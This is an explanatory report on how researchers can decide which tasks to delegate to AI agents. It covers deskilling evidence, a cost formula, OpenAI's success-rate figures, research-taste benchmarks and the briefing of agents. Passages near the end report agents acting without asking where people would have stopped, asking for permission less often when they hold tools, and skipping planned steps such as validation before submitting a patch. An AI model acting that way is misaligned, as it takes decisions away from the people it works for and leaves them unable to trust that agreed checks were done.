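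*Designing Against Deskilling* points out that guarded help of this kind prevented a loss but did not produce a gain. The benefits may be larger when the person does all the practising. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

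Evidence that experts lose skills is much thinner. In the best-known study, doctors performing colonoscopies found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the tool afterwards. Cash and colleagues treat this as a sign of skill decay. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) is more sceptical, because the study was observational and an earlier randomised trial had found no benefit from the same class of tool. It also contrasts the study with a large body of research on earlier technologies that points the other way.

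*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats aviation as a better guide. Pilots who rely on automation largely keep their ability to fly by hand but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. If agents affect researchers in the same way, an analyst might still write good code after a year of delegating but be slower to notice that a result makes no sense. No trial has yet followed experienced agent users long enough to find out.

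### Laboratory heads and plant operators

Laboratory heads have delegated most of their experiments for generations, and many remain excellent judges of research. This seems to count against the premise that judgement depends on doing the work.

Experienced researchers who delegate to agents first learned to do the work themselves. The physicist Matthew Schwartz, for example, could catch serious errors in a paper drafted by Claude because he had spent decades on similar calculations. *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* describes a research group in which most members, including the author, use agents regularly. It says the experienced members can explain every modelling choice because they learned to make such choices without agents. Consistent with this, Anthropic found that people with a working grasp of their subject succeed more often with Claude Code. When a laboratory head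 delegates an experiment to students, they learn from the work and can object to the plan. If an agent runs the experiment instead, there may be nobody in the laboratory who understands it in detail.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described an older form of this problem in industrial plants and on flight decks. Automatic systems had taken over routine control, leaving operators to watch them and step in when something went wrong. The operators' skills faded from lack of use, yet an emergency demanded more skill than normal running. She argued that operators develop knowledge of how a plant behaves only by using that knowledge and seeing the effects. The first people to monitor automated plants had run them by hand, and she reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have.

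Today's laboratory heads are in the same position as that first generation. Their success shows that delegation can work for people who trained without agents, but it is little evidence that it will work for people who always train with them.

Bainbridge also pointed out that even a veteran operator may not know the plant's current state. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator called in suddenly had to act on very little information. Similarly, a laboratory head with 30 years' experience may know how to judge an exclusion rule but not know that the agent applied one.

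She saw a deeper problem with asking people to supervise a system that outperforms them. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. A computer can weigh more factors, more quickly, than anyone can follow in real time, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

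Researchers have the advantage of more time than plant operators, who cannot go back and try again after an explosion. Researchers can stop an agent, read its code and rerun an analysis, but they still need to know what to look for.

Better agents might remove that need, although *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* argues that they will only widen the range of problems for which a supervisor has to know what a right answer looks like. That argument holds for much empirical research but fails where a program can do the checking. Nobody needs years of practice to trust a computer-checked proof, but someone still has to judge whether it proves the intended theorem.

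Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to intervene. Researchers could similarly do an occasional analysis without an agent, but Cash and colleagues list as open questions how valuable such refreshers are and how often people would need them.

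### Aims that take shape during the work

A person can't hand over a whole task if they don't yet know what to ask for. Fourie imagines a historian with an archive and two possible explanations for its contents. One is familiar, and the other is less familiar but accounts for a document that the first can't explain. If she asks a language model for a draft before stating the problem herself, it will usually return a clear version of the familiar explanation. She can still change it, but she is comparing revisions with a finished text instead of building an account from the archive.

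Fourie therefore recommends that authors write their own first account of the problem and get help with the language later. No experiment has tested this prediction on scholars. The nearest evidence he cites comes from 2,582 people who wrote about public questions, some with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. On a five-point scale, the stated attitudes of those who used the assistant ended up about 0.4 points closer to its position than those of people who wrote unaided. Most of them thought the suggestions were balanced, and warning people did not measurably reduce the effect.

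An agent can also help people discover what they want, as Peter Steinberger found when he made deliberately vague requests. Fourie's own arithmetic supports this approach. Suppose an author has 40 hours to find the best argument for a paper. If each version takes seven hours to draft and one to check, the author can test five. If a model cuts drafting to one hour, the author can test 20.

Even if drafting were instant, an hour of checking per version would limit the author to 40 versions. The extra versions help only if they differ in substance and the author can tell which is better. The historian, for example, might get 20 polished variations on the familiar explanation. An unclear aim is therefore a reason to stay involved in the work and keep reacting to it, but not to write every draft by hand.

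### Where the saved time goes

Delegation might strengthen judgement if people spent the time they saved on harder thinking. Kewenig and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether they do. One large field experiment found that AI saved knowledge workers time without detectably changing their mix of tasks. A two-year study of code completion found that developers shifted from project management towards core coding and worked alone more. Neither study shows that people used the saved time to think harder about what they should be doing.

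The easier work may also prepare people for the harder work. *Perils of the New Armchair Scholarship* (Cohen, 2026) quotes Carlo Cordasco of the University of Manchester, who is largely positive about using AI in scholarship. Cordasco suspects that his ability to hold together a complex position in a seminar may have declined because he now spends less time working through arguments from first principles. This is one person's impression, but delegation should have freed him to do more of this kind of thinking.

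Cohen tried delegation on a subject he did not know, asking Claude to read 232 state laws and regulations on child care and put them into a table. Within minutes it had also written a full report, and after a few more prompts he had what he took for a decent review essay. His wife, who studies early childhood programmes, found the data mostly correct but the conclusions clumsy and too broad. She also knew how real child-care centres differ from written policy, which the report had missed. Cohen had saved a great deal of time, but without her knowledge he could not tell where to use it.

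### Tools that make the user think

Someone who accepts that an agent should support their thinking rather than do it can still use one heavily. Sarkar, Rintel and colleagues, in *Rethinking AI in Knowledge Work*, distinguish an assistant, which finishes tasks faster, from a "tool for thought". Such a tool might help with a report by pointing out tensions between the sources, offering another reading of the data or asking probing questions.

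Kewenig and colleagues, who also work at Microsoft Research, tested one version of the idea on 297 knowledge workers. Each wrote two professional briefs with AI. For the first, a randomly chosen group used an interface that, after receiving their request, asked them to specify their goals and break the task into parts before it produced a draft. The others used the same interface without this step, and neither group had it for the second brief.

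The people who answered the questions wrote better briefs both times. In the second task they also gave the AI clearer goals and a better breakdown of the work, and there was some evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later. Participants wrote both briefs in the same session, so the trial can't show a lasting change in skill. The researchers also had not registered their analysis in advance.

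These people nevertheless rated the AI as less helpful and more mentally demanding. Conversely, Balepur and colleagues' students preferred coding agents even though they reported understanding less. User ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether a tool supports judgement, and a company that designs its product around these ratings may remove the questions that help.

In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) analysed written answers from a July 2025 survey of 860 Microsoft developers and identified 22 systems that respondents wanted built. Language models proposed and applied the categories used in the analysis, and two researchers reviewed and approved them.

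Several of these systems would support thinking directly. One is an "exploration board" for the stage when a developer has a problem, an instinct and perhaps one favourite approach. It would set out different options with their assumptions, and the developer could change the criteria or add options before committing to one. Another would compare possible software architectures and record why the developer rejected any of them. Respondents wanted agents to stay within an agreed scope, show their sources, admit uncertainty and have no more access than they need.

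However, they did not want to be interrupted. The exploration board was supposed to offer ideas only when asked, which is hard to reconcile with a tool designed to provoke its user.

Developers wanted AI to take over the assembly work around their craft but not the craft itself, a pattern Choudhuri and colleagues call "bounded delegation". They expect this boundary to last as models improve, because it reflects what developers value and feel accountable for. Their survey is weak support for that prediction. The researchers asked every respondent what they did not want AI to handle, which encourages people to name a limit, and recorded their views only once.

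Assembly work can also be how people learn their craft. Almost a fifth of those who wrote about development tasks wanted a tool that, when software failed, would gather logs, reconstruct what had happened and suggest causes, leaving the engineer to judge the diagnosis. Experienced engineers might lose little by using it, but a new engineer would miss much of the struggle with errors that seems to have taught the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study how to debug.

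### Ten papers, read two ways

Suppose the analyst with the fund records has collected ten papers on why trading grows and wants to choose a research question from them. The analyst could delegate the choice or use the agent for support:

| Stage | Delegating | Using the agent for support |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | Asks the agent to read all ten papers and recommend a question | Writes half a page on what seems puzzling and what would make a question worthwhile |
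| Reading | Reads the agent's summaries | Has the agent tabulate each paper's data, years and measures, then reads three papers closely and the methods of the others |
| Finding a gap | Receives five ranked questions | Drafts three questions, then asks the agent where the papers conflict and which questions others have answered |
| Choosing | Takes the first, or the most appealing of the five | Argues for one, asks the agent for the best case against it, and decides |

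Delegating the job might take half an hour, while doing it with the agent's support might take two days. The agent may also do parts of the job better. It won't get tired and skim the tenth paper, and it could well notice that two papers' results differ only because one measures trading in dollars and the other in shares.

What the analyst learns is likely to differ more than the list of questions does. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned about a topic through either Google search or an AI, then advised a friend from memory. The AI users spent less time learning and learned less, and their advice was shorter, less distinctive and less helpful. The Google users had to open the links and combine the sources themselves, whereas the AI did this for its users.

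An analyst who has read the methods can see why the conflict between dollars and shares matters and whether the fund records could resolve it, while an analyst who has read only the ranking has to trust the agent's reasons for it. That may not matter if the question takes an afternoon to test and is easy to drop. If it will take a year, two days of reading is about 1% of the project, and the analyst will keep drawing on the work in those papers. It would also make sense to delegate an earlier step, such as finding the ten papers among 300, provided the analyst has set the criteria and checks a sample of the rejects.

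### Where the argument holds and where it fails

The argument is most convincing for people still learning a field in which they will later have to make judgements. The randomised evidence for this group is fairly consistent, though most of it covers hours or weeks. An experienced researcher starting on an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position as a student, as Cohen found with child care. The argument is also convincing for work whose aim is unsettled, or whose result only someone with training can assess.

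Concern about skill gives experts a weaker reason to avoid delegating work in their own field. They already have the general skill, and the evidence that they will lose it is weak. They do need enough contact with each project to follow what is happening, but this may mean reviewing the agent's choices closely rather than doing the work themselves.

The argument fails for work that teaches nothing about the subject. Fourie describes a researcher who needs three hours to write a page of publishable English that a native speaker would write in one. If she has already worked out what her evidence means, she loses little of the judgement she needs as a scientist by handing over the language. The argument also fails for one-off tasks that a program can check, such as converting files between formats, and for skills that nobody involved expects to need again.

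The case for people doing the thinking themselves to maintain their skills is weakest when the practice would harm others. If a detection tool helps a doctor find more cancers, patients should not receive worse examinations so that the doctor can keep practising. The doctor may still need the skill when the tool fails, but can practise it on recorded cases, much as Bainbridge's operators could on a simulator.

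## Choosing which tasks to hand over

Most projects include some work that an agent can take over and some that the person should stay closely involved in, so it makes sense to choose task by task. The choice depends on how well the person can specify the task, how easily they can check the result and undo an error, and what they would learn by doing the work themselves.

### Four questions about a task

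The person can test whether a task is well specified by trying to describe an acceptable result in a few sentences. For joining ten years of trading files, the fund analyst could do this in a minute: one row per trading day, no duplicates, and yearly totals that match the original files. An acceptable answer to "Find out what is interesting in these records" is much harder to describe, and the analyst might recognise one only on seeing it. If the description keeps turning into a discussion of what the project is for, the task is not ready to hand over.

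The effort of checking varies just as widely. The analyst can compare yearly totals in a few minutes, but the only sure way to check a summary of ten papers is to read them, which is most of the work the summary was supposed to save. A check may also catch one kind of error and miss another. Comparing totals would show that the agent had lost a month of data, but not that it had later measured volume in the wrong unit for the analyst's purpose. The person therefore needs to know how much work it would take to find the errors that would matter.

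Fixing a wrong chart in a draft takes minutes, but correcting a figure in a published report can take days, and nobody can unsend an email to a client. The person can often hand over everything except the step that is hard to reverse. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic, in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The analyst could get similar protection by giving the agent a copy of the records and no access to the originals.

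The question about learning applies the argument for support to a single task. Joining files for the tenth time teaches the analyst almost nothing. Scrolling through the raw records for an hour might show the analyst what recording errors look like, which would help later in deciding whether an extreme day is real.

### The rule as a formula

These questions can pull in different directions, so it helps to put the answers into a common unit, the person's own hours. The person should delegate when

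b + v + (1 − p)r + qL + u < h

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h | Hours the person would need to do the task |
| b | Hours spent briefing the agent |
| v | Hours spent checking the result |
| p | Chance that the agent's result is acceptable |
| r | Hours to redo the task if the result is not acceptable |
| q | Chance that an error passes the check |
| L | Cost of an error that passes, in hours |
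| u | Understanding forgone by not doing the task, valued in hours |

The left side is the expected burden of delegating. The person briefs the agent and checks its work every time, but redoes the work only when the agent fails, so r is multiplied by the chance of failure. L is the damage an undetected error does, not counting the time to redo the task.

A rough estimate of u is the time it would take to learn the same thing later, multiplied by the chance of needing it. If learning it later would take four hours and there is a one-in-four chance of needing it, u is one hour.

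People make mistakes too, so qL should count only the extra risk that comes from using the agent. If the analyst working alone would let through just as many errors of the same kind, qL should be zero. It could be negative for work that the agent does more reliably.

The formula also leaves out the cost of running the agent. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of computation a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Anyone who pays such prices would need to convert the cost into hours and add it to the left side of the formula.

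### What OpenAI measured

The hardest number to estimate is p, and few organisations have published figures for ordinary work. OpenAI published some in November 2026 in *The jagged frontier*, its second report on how its own researchers use agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated share rose from 13% to 35%.

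OpenAI also estimated agents' success rates by type of work for August 1 to October 18. Agents succeeded without intervention 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Because these rates are not limited to two- to four-hour tasks, differences in task length may explain part of the gap.

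OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the rise in the success rate since March does not necessarily mean that agents became twice as capable. If researchers learned which tasks agents handle well and stopped delegating the others, the rate would rise even with the same model. That would still be encouraging for someone deciding what to delegate, because it would mean that people can get better at choosing.

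Success without intervention also differs from p. OpenAI's estimate may count a task as a success when the agent finished alone but delivered something wrong. It does not count a task as an unaided success if the agent needed one small correction, even though the researcher may have got a good result. Udinmwen overlooks this second case in describing agents as failing 75% of the inference coding tasks. According to OpenAI's September report, human help was common even in the longer tasks that succeeded.

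### Three tasks worked through

With those reservations, OpenAI's rates can stand in for p. The times in this example are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI. Suppose a task would take three hours to do and three hours to redo (h = r = 3), with 15 minutes for briefing (b = 0.25) and 30 minutes for checking (v = 0.5). Suppose also that no errors pass the check and the person would learn nothing from the work (q = u = 0). At a success rate of 46%, the expected cost of delegating is

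0.25 + 0.5 + (1 − 0.46) × 3 = 2.37 hours

| Success rate used for p | Cost of delegating, q = u = 0 | Cost of delegating, qL = 1 hour | Cost of doing it oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% (rate for monitoring training runs) | 1.38 hours | 2.38 hours | 3 hours |
| 46% (rate for two- to four-hour tasks) | 2.37 hours | 3.37 hours | 3 hours |
| 25% (rate for inference and serving code) | 3.00 hours | 4.00 hours | 3 hours |

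If every error is caught, delegation saves more than an hour and a half at 79% and about 38 minutes at 46%. At 25% it neither saves nor loses time.

The third column adds an expected hour of damage from undetected errors, for example if one result in 20 contained an undetected error that took 20 hours to fix. Delegation still saves time at 79%, but at 46% the person would lose about 22 minutes by delegating. Losing the chance to learn from the task also counts against delegating. If the person valued what they would have learned at more than 38 minutes, the 46% task would not be worth delegating even if checking caught every error.

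When redoing a task takes as long as doing it, the rule simplifies to ph > b + v + qL + u. The hours the agent is expected to save (ph) must exceed the hours spent on briefing (b) and checking (v), plus the hours expected to be lost to undetected errors (qL) and lost understanding (u). In this example, the break-even success rate is 25% without undetected errors and about 58% with them.

Using the same qL for all three tasks favours those where the agent fails more often, because more failures give the check more chances to miss one. If the check misses one bad result in ten and each miss wastes 20 hours, qL is 0.42 hours at a success rate of 79%, 1.08 hours at 46% and 1.5 hours at 25%. A lower success rate therefore means more time lost to unnoticed errors as well as more redone work.

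The time it takes to repair a failed attempt can matter even more. Suppose the person can usually fix one in an hour, perhaps by pointing out a wrong file or a misunderstood instruction. With q and u back at zero, delegating takes 1.29 hours when the agent's unaided success rate is 46%, and only 1.5 hours when it is 25%. So a low rate of unaided success is a poor reason to keep a task if most failures are obvious and easy to fix.

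Anyone using the formula should replace OpenAI's rates with rates from their own record. Ten attempts at similar tasks are enough to spot a task that an agent nearly always gets right or wrong, but not to tell a 40% success rate from a 60% one. With five successes in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. For tasks near the break-even point, whether to delegate makes little difference on average, so the decision doesn't need much thought.

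Some delegated work would never have been done otherwise. An analyst might ask an agent to repeat an analysis on five other funds, which would have taken days by hand. The benefit is then the value of having those results, which may be much less than the value of the hours they would have taken. This may help explain why OpenAI's researchers value agents so highly. In a survey of 101 people that The Rundown AI describes, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. That is a stated preference about a hypothetical trade, and it does not measure the time saved.

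### Tasks that come round again

It can be worth building a tool or a reusable set of instructions for tasks that recur every day or week. If building it takes S hours and it is used for n tasks, the setup time averages S/n hours per task.

In January 2026 a computer science professor described applying this kind of accounting to eight months of his own work with Claude Code. He had earlier spent three years in industrial automation in Germany, where engineers time each step of a factory process with a stopwatch. He timed his office work the same way, including the time he spent reading what the agent wrote.

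He saved no time by handing his email to an agent. It could sort his messages, summarise them and draft replies, but he still had to open each draft, check that it said what he meant and edit it. Sorting a message himself took about five seconds. After spending more than 100 hours building and improving the system, he timed it against ordinary Gmail, and Gmail was faster. Even if the system had saved 30 seconds a message, he would have needed 12,000 messages to recover the first 100 hours.

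Writing went better, with a long blog post taking him about three hours instead of days. He spent an hour speaking his ideas into a microphone, waited ten minutes for the agent, then spent two hours reviewing and editing. Nearly all the remaining time was b and v in the formula, so a faster agent would barely help him.

He still thinks that a strict calculation of hours is short-sighted. A failed attempt teaches the person something about agents, so later attempts take less time. That would be a benefit of delegating, to weigh against the understanding lost. The argument could excuse almost any waste of time, and 100 hours is a lot to spend learning that email is hard to automate. But an occasional hour is little time to spend retrying a task that agents used to fail. With the illustrative times above, delegating would have been slightly worse than doing the task by hand at the March success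 rate of 23%, but worthwhile at the October rate of 46%.

### When checking becomes the bottleneck

When people delegate more than they have time to check, the calculation can no longer treat an hour of checking like any other hour, as it has so far. OpenAI's researchers delegate more work than they could follow step by step. The Rundown AI reports that the company's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and that more than two thirds of the researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once.

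When agents speed up one stage of research, the bottleneck can move to later stages such as testing and checking. If an agent proposes 20 hypotheses a week and the analyst has time to test five, the backlog grows by 15 a week. A longer list can be useful if it contains better hypotheses and the analyst can tell which ones they are. The Rundown AI suggests that AI labs may need to spend more time on replication and review as agents generate more candidate improvements.

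OpenAI's work in mathematics shows how quickly the need for checking can grow. On October 6, 2026, the company released a collection of results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and other work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others that day. Errors do more damage when results build on one another, since L then includes everything that rests on the faulty result. OpenAI had also released formal versions of many of the proofs. A computer can check these, so v is much smaller for that part of the work.

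When checking time is scarce, the person should rank tasks by how many hours they save per hour of checking. In the worked example without undetected errors, the 79% task saves 1.62 hours and takes half an hour to check. Another task might save more, at two hours, but take two hours to check. An analyst with four hours a week for checking could delegate eight tasks like the first and save about 13 hours, or two like the second and save four.

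### Why cheap prediction could make judgement more valuable

The formula requires someone to say what counts as acceptable and how serious an error would be. *Prediction Machines* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) gives an economic reason to expect this kind of judgement to become more valuable. It treats AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap, where prediction means using the information one has to fill in information one lacks. When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it, and demand rises for its complements, the things they use alongside it. The book treats judgement, which means working out how much each possible outcome matters, as a complement to prediction.

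Suppose an agent tells the fund analyst that there is a 30% chance that an extreme trading day is a recording error. The 30% comes from the data, but whether to drop the day also depends on how harmful each mistake would be, given what the analyst wants to find out. If keeping an error would do K units of harm and dropping a real day would do D, the analyst should drop the day when 0.3K > 0.7D, or when keeping an error is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as dropping a real day. That may be true for someone describing an ordinary day's trading, but it is unlikely to be true for someone studying market panics, who needs the extreme days most.

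An agent can produce such estimates for thousands of days, and each one requires a decision that depends on the analyst's view of the harms. Easier prediction therefore creates more uses for judgement. This economic argument is much weaker if machines can easily supply the judgement too. Agrawal and colleagues accept that a machine could learn to predict a person's judgements from enough examples. Once the analyst has ruled on 200 extreme days, an agent might guess the next ruling quite well.

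### Whether judgement should stay with people

People often assume that agents are good at execution and people are better at judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests part of that assumption. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark fixes the problem in advance and measures how well a model handles the experiments.

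The benchmark contains eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model under test describes an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out and reports back, and the model then chooses the next experiment. The coding agent is the same in every run, so a model can't do well merely because it writes better code. Each run is limited to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI models.

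Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to work under the same conditions. At least two experts attempted each task. They were paid to read up on the field first and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The comparison used only the best expert attempt on each task.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as those experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that ratio, it could match the result of an expert's 40 hours of computing in a little over 17. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months.

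A laboratory whose researchers insist on choosing every experiment themselves could use more than twice the computing time to reach the same result. Many researchers also see choosing the next experiment as central to their expertise, so it would be wrong to dismiss it as mere execution.

In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much results varied when nothing important had changed, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the leading models, rarely repeated experiments to measure it. An agent that rarely repeats experiments can mistake luck for progress, so a person who lets it choose which experiments to run may still need to insist on repeats.

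Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for inventions, meaning submissions with at least one structural part that did not exist in the literature. They found none among the models' 540 submissions, but this is weak evidence that people are more original, because the experts' submissions contained none either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time to produce something new.

The most important limit is that every task had a quick and reliable score. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn ran a version that hid the scoring method and the data the model normally used to measure its progress. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the model, because the experts had worked with the score available. The result still suggests that part of the models' advantage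 comes from having a clear target.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. As evidence, they cite their first trial of agents on open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the trial with better models.

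A rejected paper shows that the whole process failed, but not whether the agent chose a poor question, ran the wrong experiments or argued badly. *TasteVal* is evidence of a gap, but not that the gap is growing. When the score was hidden, the older Claude Opus 4.5 lost a similar proportion of its efficiency as Opus 5.0 did. If agents are improving about as fast on open-ended work, but from a lower starting point, they could reach the experts' level there later, though perhaps not much later.

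Other evidence on unscored choices is less favourable to agents. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on choices that arise within long research and engineering tasks. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose correctly 59.7% of the time. A choice counted as correct only if the model got it right with the options in both orders. Models do much better in *TasteVal* than on these isolated choices, perhaps because in *TasteVal* they could see the result of a poor experiment and try something else.

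For some of these choices, it is hard to tell who is right. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 comparisons between proposals for AI safety research, based on the preferences of experienced researchers. Although it looked for cases where people agreed, it estimates that researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time. An agent that prefers a different proposal from a researcher may have worse judgement, or it may have picked the proposal that would have worked.

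OpenAI's researchers have seen the division between people and agents shift in their own work. In interviews for the November report, they still criticised agents' research judgement. They said people had come up with the ideas they were asked about behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage over agents in generating ideas would last.

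The argument for leaving judgement to people is weak if it relies on their being better at it. The best models are already better than people at choosing experiments when the goal is fixed and measurable. People probably still have an advantage in open-ended choices, but anyone who plans a career or a workflow around that advantage should retest it every few months.

People have a stronger reason to keep decisions about aims. The computer science professor points out that computing power is limited, so even agents that could do any task could not do them all at once, and someone has to decide what to use that power for. He imagines letting an agent manage his retirement savings, but only after telling it how much risk he is willing to accept. An agent might predict his answer from his past behaviour, perhaps more accurately than his financial adviser. But his own preference would still determine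 whether the prediction was correct, and he would be the one living on the money.

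## Briefing the agent and setting the points where a person decides

Someone who delegates a task but keeps the decisions about its aims has to write down what they want in a brief before the agent starts. They also have to set the decision gates, which are the points where the agent must stop and wait for an answer.

### The purpose and what would count as an answer

Many trades worked out how to brief people long before AI. *Management as AI superpower*, a business professor's essay on One Useful Thing, lists film directors' shot lists, software teams' requirements documents and the Marines' five-paragraph orders, which cover situation, mission, execution, administration and command. The essay recommends all of them as instructions for agents because they specify much the same things: what the work is for, where the delegated authority ends, what a finished result looks like, which outputs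 the person needs along the way, and what to check before reporting back.

The professor had just taught a four-day class in which executive MBA students, few of whom had coded before, used agents to build prototypes of new companies. He thought they got about ten times further than earlier classes had in a semester, and credited their experience in defining work for others. But the earlier classes didn't have these tools, so the comparison can't separate the effect of good briefing from the effect of the agents.

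People easily leave out the purpose because they already know it. If the analyst with the fund records wants to know whether the fund can absorb larger client orders, volume in dollars is the natural measure, because the orders arrive in dollars. If the question is whether investors trade their holdings more often, volume in shares is better, because a rising price doesn't inflate it. An agent told only to estimate the trend can't tell which question it is answering.

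The brief should also define what counts as an answer. Anthropic advises giving Claude a check it can run, because otherwise the user has to notice every mistake. For joining the files, it is enough to check that the yearly totals match. For the main question, the brief can specify what result would mean trading has not grown, and state that "the records can't settle this" is an acceptable finding.

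The agent can help write the brief. For larger software features, Anthropic suggests giving the agent a short description and having it interview the user about edge cases and trade-offs, then write a specification. The user gives the specification to a new session so that the interview doesn't clutter the context. The best specifications name the files involved, state what is out of scope and end with a test of the whole result.

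An interview can raise questions the person had not considered, but the agent chooses which questions to ask. An analyst who answers ten questions about date formats and chart styles, but none about units, may wrongly think the brief is complete. It is safer to write the purpose down before the interview and compare the specification with it afterwards.

### Choices the agent may not make alone

The brief should list the decisions the person wants to keep. Agents seem much better at following such a list than at guessing what would be on it.

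*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested models on 156 short scenarios, each containing an instruction, some context and one proposed action. A model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, is a reasonable way to do that. Permanently deleting it under the same instruction is riskier.

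The instructions in these scenarios were ambiguous, and ten models agreed with the majority of three human annotators only 51–73% of the time. The annotators often disagreed too, with each matching the other two in 74–80% of scenarios. But some models clearly leaned towards acting. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in 55% of the scenarios where the annotators would have stopped.

When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, the three models Pochampally tested scored between 97.3% and 100%. The score is the average of a model's accuracy on cases where it should act and cases where it should ask. The models' only errors were unnecessary questions. The ambiguous cases, where the models scored poorly, were different ones, so the comparison does not prove that a written rule would have fixed them. But the high scores make it unlikely that the models did poorly on the ambiguous cases because they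 could not follow rules.

Models also asked the user less often when doing a task than when judging proposed actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements, but asked the user a question in only 4.2% of the same scenarios when it had tools and a task to finish. The rate fell for all ten models. The cause is unclear because the two set-ups differed in several ways, and the version with tools never mentioned permission. Still, an agent's assurance that it would check before dropping data is weak evidence that it will. The scenarios were synthetic and the annotators were three computer science students, so none of these rates is a reliable forecast for real work.

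A list can cover only the choices its writer thought of, so the brief also needs a general rule, such as reporting any choice that a competent colleague might have made differently and that could change the answer. Some consequential choices will still never reach a person for a decision, because an agent may apply the rule badly and a second model may not catch what it misses. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, had eight models look through 100 real coding sessions for decisions that needed the user's attention. None scored above 0.52 out of 1 at identifying the decision the user later objected to.

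The brief should list only the choices that could change the result, because Anthropic reports that Claude starts to ignore rules when its file of standing instructions gets too long.

### Agreeing a plan

Claude Code has a "plan mode", in which the agent can read files but not change them. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for engineers, describes how the engineer corrects a written plan before the agent writes any code. Without a plan to review, a reviewer first sees the finished change, which is slow to rework. If the analyst's agent proposes to "remove outliers", asking which ones takes a minute and may save an afternoon. Planning also takes time, though, and Anthropic advises skipping it when the user could describe the whole change in one sentence.

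Approving a plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which an agent tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. They scored how closely each run followed its plan:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

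Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share it began in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases of its own. One agent read the code, patched it and submitted the result, skipping two of the four planned phases. Its coverage was therefore 0.5, and its patch did not fix the bug.

Liu and colleagues found that agents fixed more bugs with the standard plan than with none, and that repeating the plan every five steps reduced departures from it and improved results. A poor plan led to worse results than no plan. Even sensible additions to a plan could worsen results when they did not fit the model's usual way of working, so a person who rewrites an agent's plan should have a reason for each change. The study used small or older models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1. Newer agents may keep to plans better, but repeating the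 plan at the start of each piece of work takes almost no effort.

### Splitting the work into pieces

A good piece of work is small enough to review properly and ends in something a person can check. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on where to divide work. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, recorded 48 freelance professionals and four agent systems doing the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. To compare the professionals and the agents, they grouped the recorded clicks and commands into steps such as gathering files or cleaning data.

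The agents took 88% less time than people on tasks that both completed, but their success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower. In one case, the Manus agent failed a data analysis because it got stuck finding the files. When a person collected the files first, the agent did the rest correctly and 68.7% faster than a person working alone. This was a single demonstration with a 2025 agent, and finding files is no longer much of an obstacle. The method is still useful because a person can identify the step where the agent fails, do that step, and delegate the rest.

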